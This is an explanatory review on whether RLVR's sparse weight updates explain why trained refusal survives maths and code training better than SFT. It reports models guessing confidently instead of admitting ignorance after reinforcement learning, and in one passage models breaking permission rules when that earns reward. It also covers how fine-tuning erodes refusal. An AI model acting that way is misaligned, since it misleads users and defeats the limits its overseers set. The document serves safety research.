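# Sparse weight updates in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and whether they explain why refusal survives

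## The explanation and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on answers it produces itself. An automatic check scores each answer, for example by comparing a maths result with the known one or by running a program's tests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an older and simpler method, trains the model to reproduce a fixed set of written answers. Developers use both methods to make chat models better at maths and code, often after the models have learned to refuse harmful requests.

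Refusal seems to survive RLVR better than SFT. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that models answered far more harmful requests after SFT on maths, while RLVR on maths or code left the rate roughly unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning left most of a model's weights unchanged, whereas SFT altered nearly all of them. Refusal may survive RLVR because RLVR changes so little of the model, but that explanation leaves out several steps.

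### Weights and refusal

A language model computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by matrices of weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. It writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model's policy, written π(y | x), is the probability it gives to each possible answer y for a prompt x. Training changes only the weights, so anything the model gains or loses in training results from changes to them.

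Refusal here means declining to carry out a harmful request. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to continue text, and developers train refusal in afterwards, often by SFT. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as a weighted mixture:

L = α · Σ l(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ l(harmless request, helpful answer)

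Here l measures how improbable the written answer is under the model, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on refusing and may make the model less useful. The second sum keeps the model helpful on ordinary requests.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to refuse. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes a reward computed by detecting whether the final answer is a refusal and comparing this with a label that marks the request as harmful or not. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes SFT on written safety assessments of answers, followed by reinforcement learning with safety rewards. So RLVR does not inherently preserve refusal, and when the reward depends on refusing, it changes refusal as intended. The puzzle is why refusal survives runs in which the reward depends only on maths or code.

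RLVR runs often come late in training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after pretraining, uses the open model Tülu 3 to illustrate a standard recipe. It was trained with SFT on about a million examples, then on about a million pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then with RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning tends not to "squash" a model's general capabilities. He gives the example of Tülu 3, which kept a broad range of skills through reinforcement learning on maths prompts alone.

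A common method for the middle stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the pairs directly and samples no answers during training. For a prompt x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, its loss is

L_DPO = − log σ( β · [ log π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) − log π(b | x)/π_ref(b | x) ] )

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with where it started. DPO matters here because much of the evidence on sparse updates comes from models that developers trained with DPO and its relatives, with no automatic check of correctness anywhere.

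### One step of SFT

Take a prompt x and a written answer with tokens y_1 to y_T. The model reads the prompt and the first t − 1 tokens of the answer and gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L_SFT = − Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

A token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token it gave 0.02 adds about 3.9. Lambert notes that prompt tokens are excluded from the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions. The training program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and an optimiser shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

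A person or another model usually writes the answer. The loss is largest where that answer differs from what the model being trained would have written, so much of the training may go into matching wording and style that have little to do with getting the sum right.

### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their work on the DeepSeekMath models, is a common algorithm for RLVR. It starts with a prompt and no written answer. The current model produces a group of answers, say eight, and the check gives each a reward r, here 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. GRPO then scores each answer against its own group:

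A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score. The optimiser shifts the weights to make tokens from the correct answers more probable and tokens from the wrong ones less probable. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the reward from that prompt contributes nothing to the update.

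The quantity that GRPO maximises (its loss is the same thing with the sign reversed) is

J_GRPO = average over answers and tokens of min( ρ · A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the model now being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled the answer. Clipping removes any further gain once a token's probability has moved by more than a fraction ε in the rewarded direction. The last term penalizes drift from the reference model, and some developers leave it out.

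That penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over answers y sampled from π, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, the trained model refuses it 50% of the time, and every answer is classed as either "refuses" or "complies". The divergence is then 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The order of the models matters, since swapping them gives about 0.37.

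In an ordinary maths run, though, the training program computes the penalty only on maths problems, never on harmful requests. A model could stay very close to its reference on every one of those problems and still drift on requests that training never included. Only experiments can show whether this happens.

### Update sparsity, and why it is not the same as low rank

Update sparsity is the share of weights that training leaves as they were:

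update sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights / number of all weights)

Mukherjee and colleagues count two stored values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, and their percentages depend partly on that threshold. The update mask is the set of positions where the stored weight changed, and the subnetwork is the set of weights at those positions. The unchanged weights remain in the model and take part in every calculation, so a sparse update does not make the model sparse.

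It would be easy to picture a sparse update as a small, contained one, which touches only a narrow part of what the model computes. A matrix with sixteen weights shows why this does not follow. Suppose training adds the following amounts to them:

```
0.01   0      0      0
0      0.01   0      0
0      0      0.01   0
0      0      0      0.01
```

Twelve of the sixteen weights stay the same, so the update sparsity is 75%. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. No row of this update is a combination of the other three, so its rank is 4, the highest possible. If training instead added 0.01 to all sixteen weights, the update sparsity would be zero, but every row of the update would be the same, so its rank would be 1.

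Each update changes the layer's output by the update matrix times the input. When every entry of the matrix is 0.01, each output number changes by 0.01 times the sum of the input's entries, so any input whose entries add up to zero produces the same output as before. The diagonal update changes the output for every input except zero. In this example, the sparse update therefore affects more inputs than the dense one.

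Real updates from reinforcement learning resemble the diagonal case in having nearly full rank. In four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average rank of the update matrices was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. This is not very surprising, since rank counts every direction of change, however small, and changes scattered over a large matrix tend to give nearly full rank. But it does mean that sparsity alone gives no reason to think harmful requests pass through the changed layers unaffected.

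### The explanation in four claims

Written out in full, the explanation is this:

1. RLVR changes few of the model's weights.
2. It changes roughly the same ones each time, across random seeds and training data.
3. Refusal does not depend on those weights.
4. A behaviour whose weights are untouched stays as it was.

All four are needed. The first is necessary for the contrast with SFT, but it explains little by itself. Suppose refusal depended on just 100 weights and RLVR changed a random 20% of the model. The chance of missing all 100 would be 0.8 to the power of 100, about two in ten billion. If RLVR changed only 5%, the chance would still be under 1%. Real updates are not random, and refusal may survive changes to a few of those weights, so these figures do not estimate the actual chance that refusal survives. They do show that changing few weights gives refusal little protection unless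 the changes mostly miss the weights it depends on.

The explanation therefore has to include claims about where the updates fall and how consistent their location is across runs. If each run changed a different set of weights, there would be no fixed set for refusal to be independent of. Refusal might then survive a maths run by luck, and we could not infer that it would survive the next run on code.

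The fourth claim can fail, even though it looks like a truism. Imagine that an early layer of a model computes a score for how harmful a request looks, and that a later layer produces a refusal whenever the score exceeds 0.5. Training changes the early layer, and the score for some request falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The model now complies, although no weight in the later layer has changed. In a sense the early layer is part of refusal too, but if we count it, the weights on which refusal depends extend back through the network to everything that shapes the score, and it becomes much harder to believe that RLVR misses them all. A narrower definition of the refusal weights therefore makes the third claim more plausible and the fourth less so.

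All four together would explain why refusal survives RLVR, but not why SFT damages it. Explaining the damage also requires that SFT reaches the weights refusal depends on and changes them in a harmful way. Dense change alone is not enough, because SFT is also one of the ways developers train models to refuse.

### Who proposed it, and how firmly

The idea goes back to a remark by Mukherjee and colleagues, who found sparse updates after reinforcement learning and dense ones after SFT. They wrote that their results support earlier findings that reinforcement learning better preserves pretrained capabilities, "potentially by updating substantially fewer parameters". They repeat the point later in the paper, with "possibly" in place of "potentially".

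Their caution was warranted, because they were writing about capabilities, meaning what a model learned to do in pretraining, and did not test refusal. They also did not test whether old capabilities survived, and relied instead on work by Chu and colleagues and by Setlur and colleagues. In their own experiment, they retrained models with every weight outside the subnetwork frozen. These models matched or beat ordinarily trained ones on benchmarks in logic, science and mathematics. This is good evidence that learning the new task does not require changing the remaining weights, but it does not show that the old behaviour resides in them.

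They also proposed that the updates are sparse because the model trains on text close to what it would already write. If that is right, training on such text might also protect old behaviour by another route, and sparsity would accompany the protection without causing it. *The path not taken*, a research team's summary of its theory of RLVR, gives a somewhat similar explanation, deriving both the apparent sparsity and the reduced forgetting from the same constraints on the update.

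Later writers have been less careful. Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, suggests that reinforcement learning preserves knowledge because it "simply leaves most weights (and thus knowledge) unchanged". By writing "thus", Balashov assumes the third and fourth claims. The paper also should not count as a second source for the finding, because its numbers follow those of Mukherjee and colleagues very closely and it wrongly expands GRPO as "Gated PPO".

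*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) extends the inference to unwanted traits. It reports that groups of problematic words in a base model's output layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into scores for each token, persist through later training, and it cites the sparsity of reinforcement learning updates as a reason. The paper invokes the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far a matrix's main directions can turn when a small change is added to it. That limit depends on the size of the change relative to the gaps between the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each direction, and not on how many entries change. A sparse update with a few large entries could therefore turn those directions further than a dense update with many tiny ones.

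Cho and colleagues tested refusal and explain its survival without using sparsity. Their argument relies on the KL penalty and on the assumption that an answer's correctness is statistically independent of its safety. They did not count how many weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues counted them but did not test refusal.

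## What happens to refusal after RLVR and after SFT

Researchers knew that SFT could weaken refusal well before anyone compared it with RLVR. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). Even harmless training data can have this effect. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests a defence using Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and notes that training on it is enough to weaken refusal.

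*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that SFT on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, also substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than SFT on harmful examples did. The training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank addition to them, so even a tightly constrained update reduced safety.

SFT makes some models easier to attack but not others. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares five models before and after SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 model. Under one kind of attack, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B became harder to attack, and the other two showed negligible improvement. Any comparison of RLVR with SFT therefore depends heavily on the starting model and the source of the training answers.

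### The experiment by Cho and colleagues

Cho and colleagues measured eight pairs of models, each made up of a starting model from the Qwen2.5 family and a further-trained version of it. Six of the trained versions came from RLVR (five on maths, one on code) and two from SFT. Cho and colleagues did three of the RLVR runs themselves and took the other trained models from public releases.

The 1,418 harmful requests came from five existing sets. I-BeaverTails supplied 1,000, covering many kinds of harm. The others were I-CoNa (178 instructions to produce hate speech), I-Controversial (40 prompts on polarizing topics such as immigration), I-PhysicalSafety (100 unsafe requests about physical dangers) and Q-Harm (100 harmful questions).

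Two automatic judges evaluated the answers. One predicts a harmfulness score from 0 (safest) to 4 (most harmful). The other, the HarmBench classifier, labels each answer as harmful or not, and the harmfulness rate is the share labeled harmful. Cho and colleagues then subtracted each starting model's results from those of its trained version, so a positive difference means that training made the model more harmful.

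| | Change in score | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, six pairs | −0.019 | −0.032 |
| SFT, two pairs | +0.828 | +0.2475 |

After SFT, the models gave about 25 more harmful answers per hundred requests. After RLVR, they gave about three fewer.

Neither judge measures refusal directly. The HarmBench classifier's instructions exclude vague or very short answers from what counts as harmful, so a model that rambles in reply to a harmful request can be scored as harmless without refusing.

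### The six RLVR pairs, one at a time

The RLVR average combines very different cases. Cho and colleagues report results for each model on each set of prompts, and weighting every prompt equally gives these harmfulness rates:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
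| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code (CodeR1) | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The rate of harmful answers fell in only two RLVR pairs. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that had little refusal to lose, since it gave harmful answers to about 60% of the requests before RLVR began. In the other four pairs the rate rose by between 0.6 and 4 percentage points. Without the two maths-model pairs, the RLVR average changes from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 2.4. That is still only about a tenth of the rise after SFT, but it suggests that RLVR can weaken refusal slightly.

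The maths model may not have learned to refuse more, either. After training with REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar in purpose to GRPO, its harmfulness rate on I-BeaverTails fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, but its harmfulness score barely changed, from 2.90 to 2.76 out of 4. If the model had started refusing a quarter of the requests, both measures should have fallen substantially. Perhaps its harmful answers became too vague for the HarmBench classifier to count.

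Cho and colleagues support their conclusion with p-values of 0.971 for the RLVR score and 1.000 for the rate. The test was one-sided, so each p-value is the probability of getting an average at least as high as the observed one if training had no effect. The observed averages were below zero, and most averages would be higher than that if training had no effect, so the p-values are close to 1. They show only that the pooled average did not go up, not that nothing changed.

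The pooled rate did change, since the 95% confidence interval for the change, −0.041 to −0.023, excludes zero. To show that RLVR leaves refusal alone, a study would have to choose in advance a change small enough to ignore, say two percentage points either way, and find that the whole interval lies within that range. This would also have to hold for models that refuse well at the start, because in a pooled average a large fall in a model that hardly refuses can cancel small rises in models that do.

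### The starting model that both methods share

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the only model in the study that went through both RLVR and SFT, so it gives the fairest comparison. Its harmfulness rate on I-BeaverTails was 0.099 before either kind of training. The rate was 0.157 for the RLVR version, and 0.275 and 0.503 for the two SFT versions, OpenThinker and s1.1. RLVR added about six harmful answers per hundred requests, about a third of what OpenThinker's training added and a seventh of what s1.1's did.

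The rise after RLVR is probably real. The standard errors are 0.009 before training and 0.012 after, so the rise is nearly four times its own standard error if we treat the two results as independent. The rise is also confined to I-BeaverTails. On the other four sets together, the rates correspond to about 40 harmful answers out of 418 before RLVR and about 39 after. SFT increased harmful answers on those sets too, though unevenly. OpenThinker's rate more than tripled on Q-Harm, from 0.10 to 0.33, but fell slightly on the hate speech prompts.

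So RLVR did much less harm than SFT from the same start, but the algorithm was not the only difference between the two kinds of training. OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from long written reasoning and improved greatly at maths. On AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, the starting model solved 13.3%, OpenThinker 60.0%, s1.1 53.3% and the RLVR version 16.7%. On the easier MATH500, RLVR raised the score from 81.6% to 82.2%. Since the RLVR run changed the model's maths ability so little, it might be expected to change little else.

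This objection does not explain every result, because some of the smaller models learned much more from RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score rose from 64.6% to 78.2% after RLVR, while its harmfulness rate rose by less than three points. But Qwen2.5-7B is a pretrained model without instruction training, so it is a poor test of whether trained refusal survives.

Long reasoning may cause some of the harm by itself. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models, which let the user switch a reasoning mode on or off without changing any weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. If reasoning has the same effect in OpenThinker and s1.1, some of the harm that Cho and colleagues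 attribute to SFT comes from the long reasoning those models learned to write, and RLVR that produced equally long reasoning might do similar harm.

The prompt may also have affected the comparison. Cho and colleagues used a minimal template with no system message that began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." They chose it to test safety without outside help, but starting the answer this way may lead a model to work on a request it would otherwise have refused. They also used this template for their own RLVR training, while OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from differently formatted text. When Cho and colleagues tried a blank template on their 32B RLVR model, its harmfulness scores changed. They did not report the same check for the SFT models, so we do not know how much of the gap would remain if each model received prompts in its usual format.

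Cho and colleagues did not count how many weights changed, so their results cannot link refusal to sparse updates. In five of the eight pairs, both models are public, so someone could count the changed weights without training anything. Even then, with only two SFT models, the evidence for a correlation would be weak.

### The same tasks taught by both methods

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) removed several of these differences in *Retaining by Doing*. They started from four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. They taught each model one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). SFT used correct answers written by the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and RLVR used GRPO. Both methods ran for two passes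 over the training data.

After each run they tested the model on tasks it had not trained on, including two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. For the two larger models, the average loss on these other tasks, in percentage points, was:

| Model and task taught | Gain on the task, SFT | Gain on the task, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, SFT | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
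| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

(A negative loss means that the average improved.)

On Countdown, both models improved more than twice as much with GRPO as with SFT, and GRPO caused no average loss elsewhere. A lack of learning therefore does not explain why RLVR preserves old behaviour. Together with Cho and colleagues' results, this makes the evidence for a difference between the methods much stronger than those results alone.

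The table doesn't show how refusal changed, because Chen and colleagues averaged the two safety sets with three other tasks and did not report them separately. In that average, a five-point gain on maths would cancel a five-point loss on one safety set. The losses after SFT are so large and widespread that refusal may have declined too. After GRPO, the average change is close to zero, which is encouraging but compatible with the small losses in Cho and colleagues' results.

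The damage from SFT also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When Chen and colleagues lowered it, the model lost less performance on other tasks but did worse on the task they wanted to teach, even after more passes over the data.

### Runs after which models did not refuse

The most worrying results come from *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025), which tested reasoning models on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts, and used GPT-5 to judge the final answers. The starting models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the versions trained to reason gave them 60% to 95% of the time. Most of the reasoning models were trained with SFT, but Yong and Bach list two as trained with reinforcement learning alone.

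If that description is right, refusal does not reliably survive RLVR, but the description is wrong for one of the two models. Nvidia's Nemotron model started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained by SFT on R1's reasoning, as Yong and Bach acknowledge in a note. They compared Nemotron with the model from before both the SFT and the RLVR, so the SFT may have caused all of the damage.

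The other model, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is harder to dismiss. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) describes its training on 47,000 maths examples and presents it as the best balance of better reasoning and retained general ability among the models compared. A model can apparently keep its general abilities and still answer harmful requests. But Yong and Bach give its starting point only as "Qwen3", a name that covers both pretrained models and models with chat training. If the run began from a pretrained model, there was much less refusal for RLVR to preserve, and a comparison with the chat model would overstate how much refusal RLVR removed.

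Yong and Bach also set a low threshold for harm. Their judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and they counted anything above 1 as harmful, including answers that offered only vague general guidance. The HarmBench classifier would not count many of those answers as harmful, so their rates are not comparable with those of Cho and colleagues.

Another experiment by Yong and Bach shows that SFT need not remove refusal. The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which was trained on about 1,000 reasoning examples, gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the StrongReject prompts. When they repeated the training from the same Qwen model with the same settings but added 50 examples of reasoning about safety, the rate fell to 4.9%. They did not count changed weights, but there is no obvious reason why 50 extra examples would make SFT change far fewer of them. The extra examples presumably retaught refusal as fast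 as the others weakened it, so the number of changed weights probably did not determine whether refusal survived.

Latif and colleagues add evidence from Olmo 3, a model family with released models from each stage of training. SFT produced most of the refusal. In the branch trained to follow instructions, the share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 39.0% for the pretrained model to 3.0% after SFT. It rose after DPO, then fell to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. The developers changed both the data and the method at each stage, so we cannot attribute the last drop to reinforcement learning itself.

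The same family includes models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. After training on maths, the unsafe rate fell from 39.0% to 35.1% on SORRY-Bench but rose from 35.4% to 39.2% on AILuminate, a second set of harmful prompts, so there seems to be very little overall change. Training on code brought the SORRY-Bench rate down to 25.7%, while training on general tasks raised it to 55.7%. These models had no refusal training to lose, but the spread suggests that reinforcement learning does not have a single effect on safety. Safety can fall sharply when breaking a rule earns reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), safe completion of tasks under restricted permissions fell from 72.9% to 25.0%.

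### Other trained behaviours

Chat ability follows the same pattern as the other skills that Chen and colleagues measured. They tested it with AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after it learned Countdown by SFT, but was 42.0% after it learned the task by GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate went from 36.5% to 0.4% after SFT and to 34.6% after GRPO. A model that never wins has presumably stopped answering ordinary requests properly, so SFT on a narrow task can cause a general breakdown that isn't specific to refusal.

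Neither Cho and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested truthfulness or sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. RLVR weakens a related behaviour, admitting ignorance. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models by reinforcement learning on competition maths and then gave them questions with no answer, such as problems with an essential number removed. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. Training reduced the rate of these replies by more than 80% in some cases. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied this way to at most 1% of the questions in each of the three test sets, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to at most 9%.

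The models learned to guess because every problem in the ordinary training set had an answer, so "I don't know" always received a reward of 0 while a guess sometimes received 1. They also guessed outside maths, on factual questions such as where all aliens are located. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the share of factual questions to which Llama replied "I don't know" rose from 1% to 70%.

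Declining a harmful request is a different behaviour, and a maths run does not normally penalize it because its prompts contain no harmful requests. That may be the main reason it survives better. If so, refusal could disappear in a run where refusing lowered the reward, even if that run changed few weights.

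## How many weights change, and whether they are the same ones

Anyone can check whether RLVR changes few weights if a model's developers have released copies from before and after training. Mukherjee and colleagues took such pairs from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and compared the two copies in each pair weight by weight. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001, to allow for the rounding of stored numbers.

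In the ten reinforcement learning models in their main table, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. In three SFT models, only 6% to 15% did. Seven of the ten are:

| Model after training | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | PPO | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
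| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tülu-3-70B-DPO | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus-7B-KTO | KTO | 96.0% |

PPO is the older reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO builds on. PRIME checks the final result and adds learned rewards for the steps of the answer. KTO is related to DPO and learns from existing answers labeled good or bad.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for more than 8,000 steps, straight from a pretrained model, yet a surprising 86% of the weights still matched. The two highest figures, though, come from DPO and KTO, which sample no answers during training. Only four of the ten models learned from their own answers, as RLVR models do, and their figures range from 68.5% to 86.0%.

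An appendix to the paper includes a model trained with ORPO, another relative of DPO, in which only 53.2% of the weights stayed the same, well below the range in the main table. The appendix also repeats the counts with stricter tolerances. When Mukherjee and colleagues ignored only differences of up to 0.00000001, the share of unchanged weights fell from 96.0% to 71.8% for the KTO model and from 80.8% to 52.5% for the PPO model, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for DeepSeek-Math. So KTO had changed about a quarter of the model's weights by amounts below the main count's tolerance.

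### Where in the model the changes fall

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a similar share of weights in nearly every layer and matrix, so it did not leave most layers untouched, where refusal might have been safe. The only exception was the layer normalization weights, which rescale the numbers passing between parts of the model and hardly changed.

*AuroraRL* (2026) describes the same pattern in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Over 800 rounds of training, nearly every matrix changed, but only a small part of each. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, looked for untouched regions in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, where training could have skipped some "expert" blocks because each token passes through only a few of them. In each of ten consecutive updates, 98% of the expert matrices changed, and only 14 matrices never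 changed. If refusal survives because training misses the weights it depends on, those weights must be inside matrices that training does change.

The updates are not always close to full rank, either. Mukherjee and colleagues reported ranks above 99% of the maximum for four released models. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) later ran GRPO themselves on Qwen3 models for *Do We Need Adam?*. With AdamW, the usual optimiser, 86.7% to 92.0% of the weights stayed the same, and the updates had about 87% to 88% of the maximum rank. They call this measure "effective rank", so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

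The same experiments show that these numbers depend heavily on the optimiser. AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each weight, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. With SGD, at least 99.8% of the weights stayed the same and the rank fell to about 25%, yet the models learned about equally well. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, Qwen3-8B averaged 69.5 over six tests after training with AdamW and 70.0 after training with SGD, although AdamW had changed 8.7% of its weights and SGD only about 0.01%. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much the model learned. Comparing such a pair would also test the sparsity explanation unusually directly, because if fewer changed weights protect refusal, the SGD version should refuse more reliably.

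### A count suited to the number format

Developers store most models in bf16 (bfloat16), a 16-bit format in which the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with the size of the numbers. A fixed tolerance ignores this, so it can count a weight as unchanged when its stored value has moved. Zhu and colleagues, the team behind *The path not taken*, used a relative tolerance instead. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two stored values differed by no more than 0.1% of the larger one:

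|w_after − w_before| ≤ 0.001 · max(|w_before|, |w_after|)

In bf16, two different numbers are always further apart than this, so the test amounts to asking whether the two values are identical.

By this measure, between 36.3% and 91.7% of the weights stayed the same after RLVR, and between 0.6% and 18.8% after SFT. Unlike Balashov's numbers, these are new measurements, mostly of newer models, so they independently support the contrast between the two methods. But RLVR changed more than half of the weights in some models, so the measurements don't support the broader claim that it leaves most weights unchanged.

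The choice of test explains much of the difference from the earlier figures. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 to some of the same models:

| Model | Training | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR, maths | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | RLVR, code | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% | 2.8% |

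For the two RLVR models, the fixed tolerance hides changes to about a quarter of all weights.

The fairest comparison in Zhu and colleagues' table is between two models trained on maths from Qwen3-14B-Base, one by RLVR and the other by SFT, which ended up about equally good at maths. RLVR left 68.3% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 18.8%. The RLVR model is UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL. Yong and Bach left its starting point unclear, but Zhu and colleagues list the pretrained model as its starting point, so this run probably had little refusal to preserve.

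SFT can leave most weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues list a small maths model, MiniMath, in which 60.4% of the weights stayed the same after SFT. They also list a 7-billion-parameter model in which only 46.5% stayed the same after reinforcement learning with an algorithm called GPG. The two models had different starting points, so this is not a controlled comparison, but we cannot tell from the count alone which method a developer used. SFT updates can also be sparse when a model is trained on its own answers, which matters for the competing explanation.

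### Longer runs and larger models

A short run might leave many weights unchanged only because it ended before they could change. To check this, Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 saved copies from one PRIME run with the model it started from. The share of unchanged weights fell at first, then levelled off at around 80%. About 72% of the weights never visibly changed, and another 8% changed but later returned to their starting values. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the length of training matters less as a run goes on, citing DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for over twenty times as many steps with 86% of its weights unchanged.

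R1-Zero is a weak comparison, though, because it is about a hundred times larger than the PRIME model, and larger models within a family tend to have sparser updates. For example, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

Zhu and colleagues' table includes five RLVR models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In the three trained only on maths or only on code, 45.5% to 53.8% of the weights stayed the same. The other two come from a project in which Nvidia trained the model for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. In those, only 38.4% and 36.3% of the weights stayed the same. The broader training data may account for part of this difference, but Wu and colleagues found that the share of unchanged weights also gradually declined within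 single PPO runs, in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters.

These figures weaken the first claim of the explanation for the long, varied runs that developers are likely to want. If RLVR changes over 60% of the weights, the small size of the update mask can't explain why refusal survives. The changes would have to avoid the important weights or be too small to matter.

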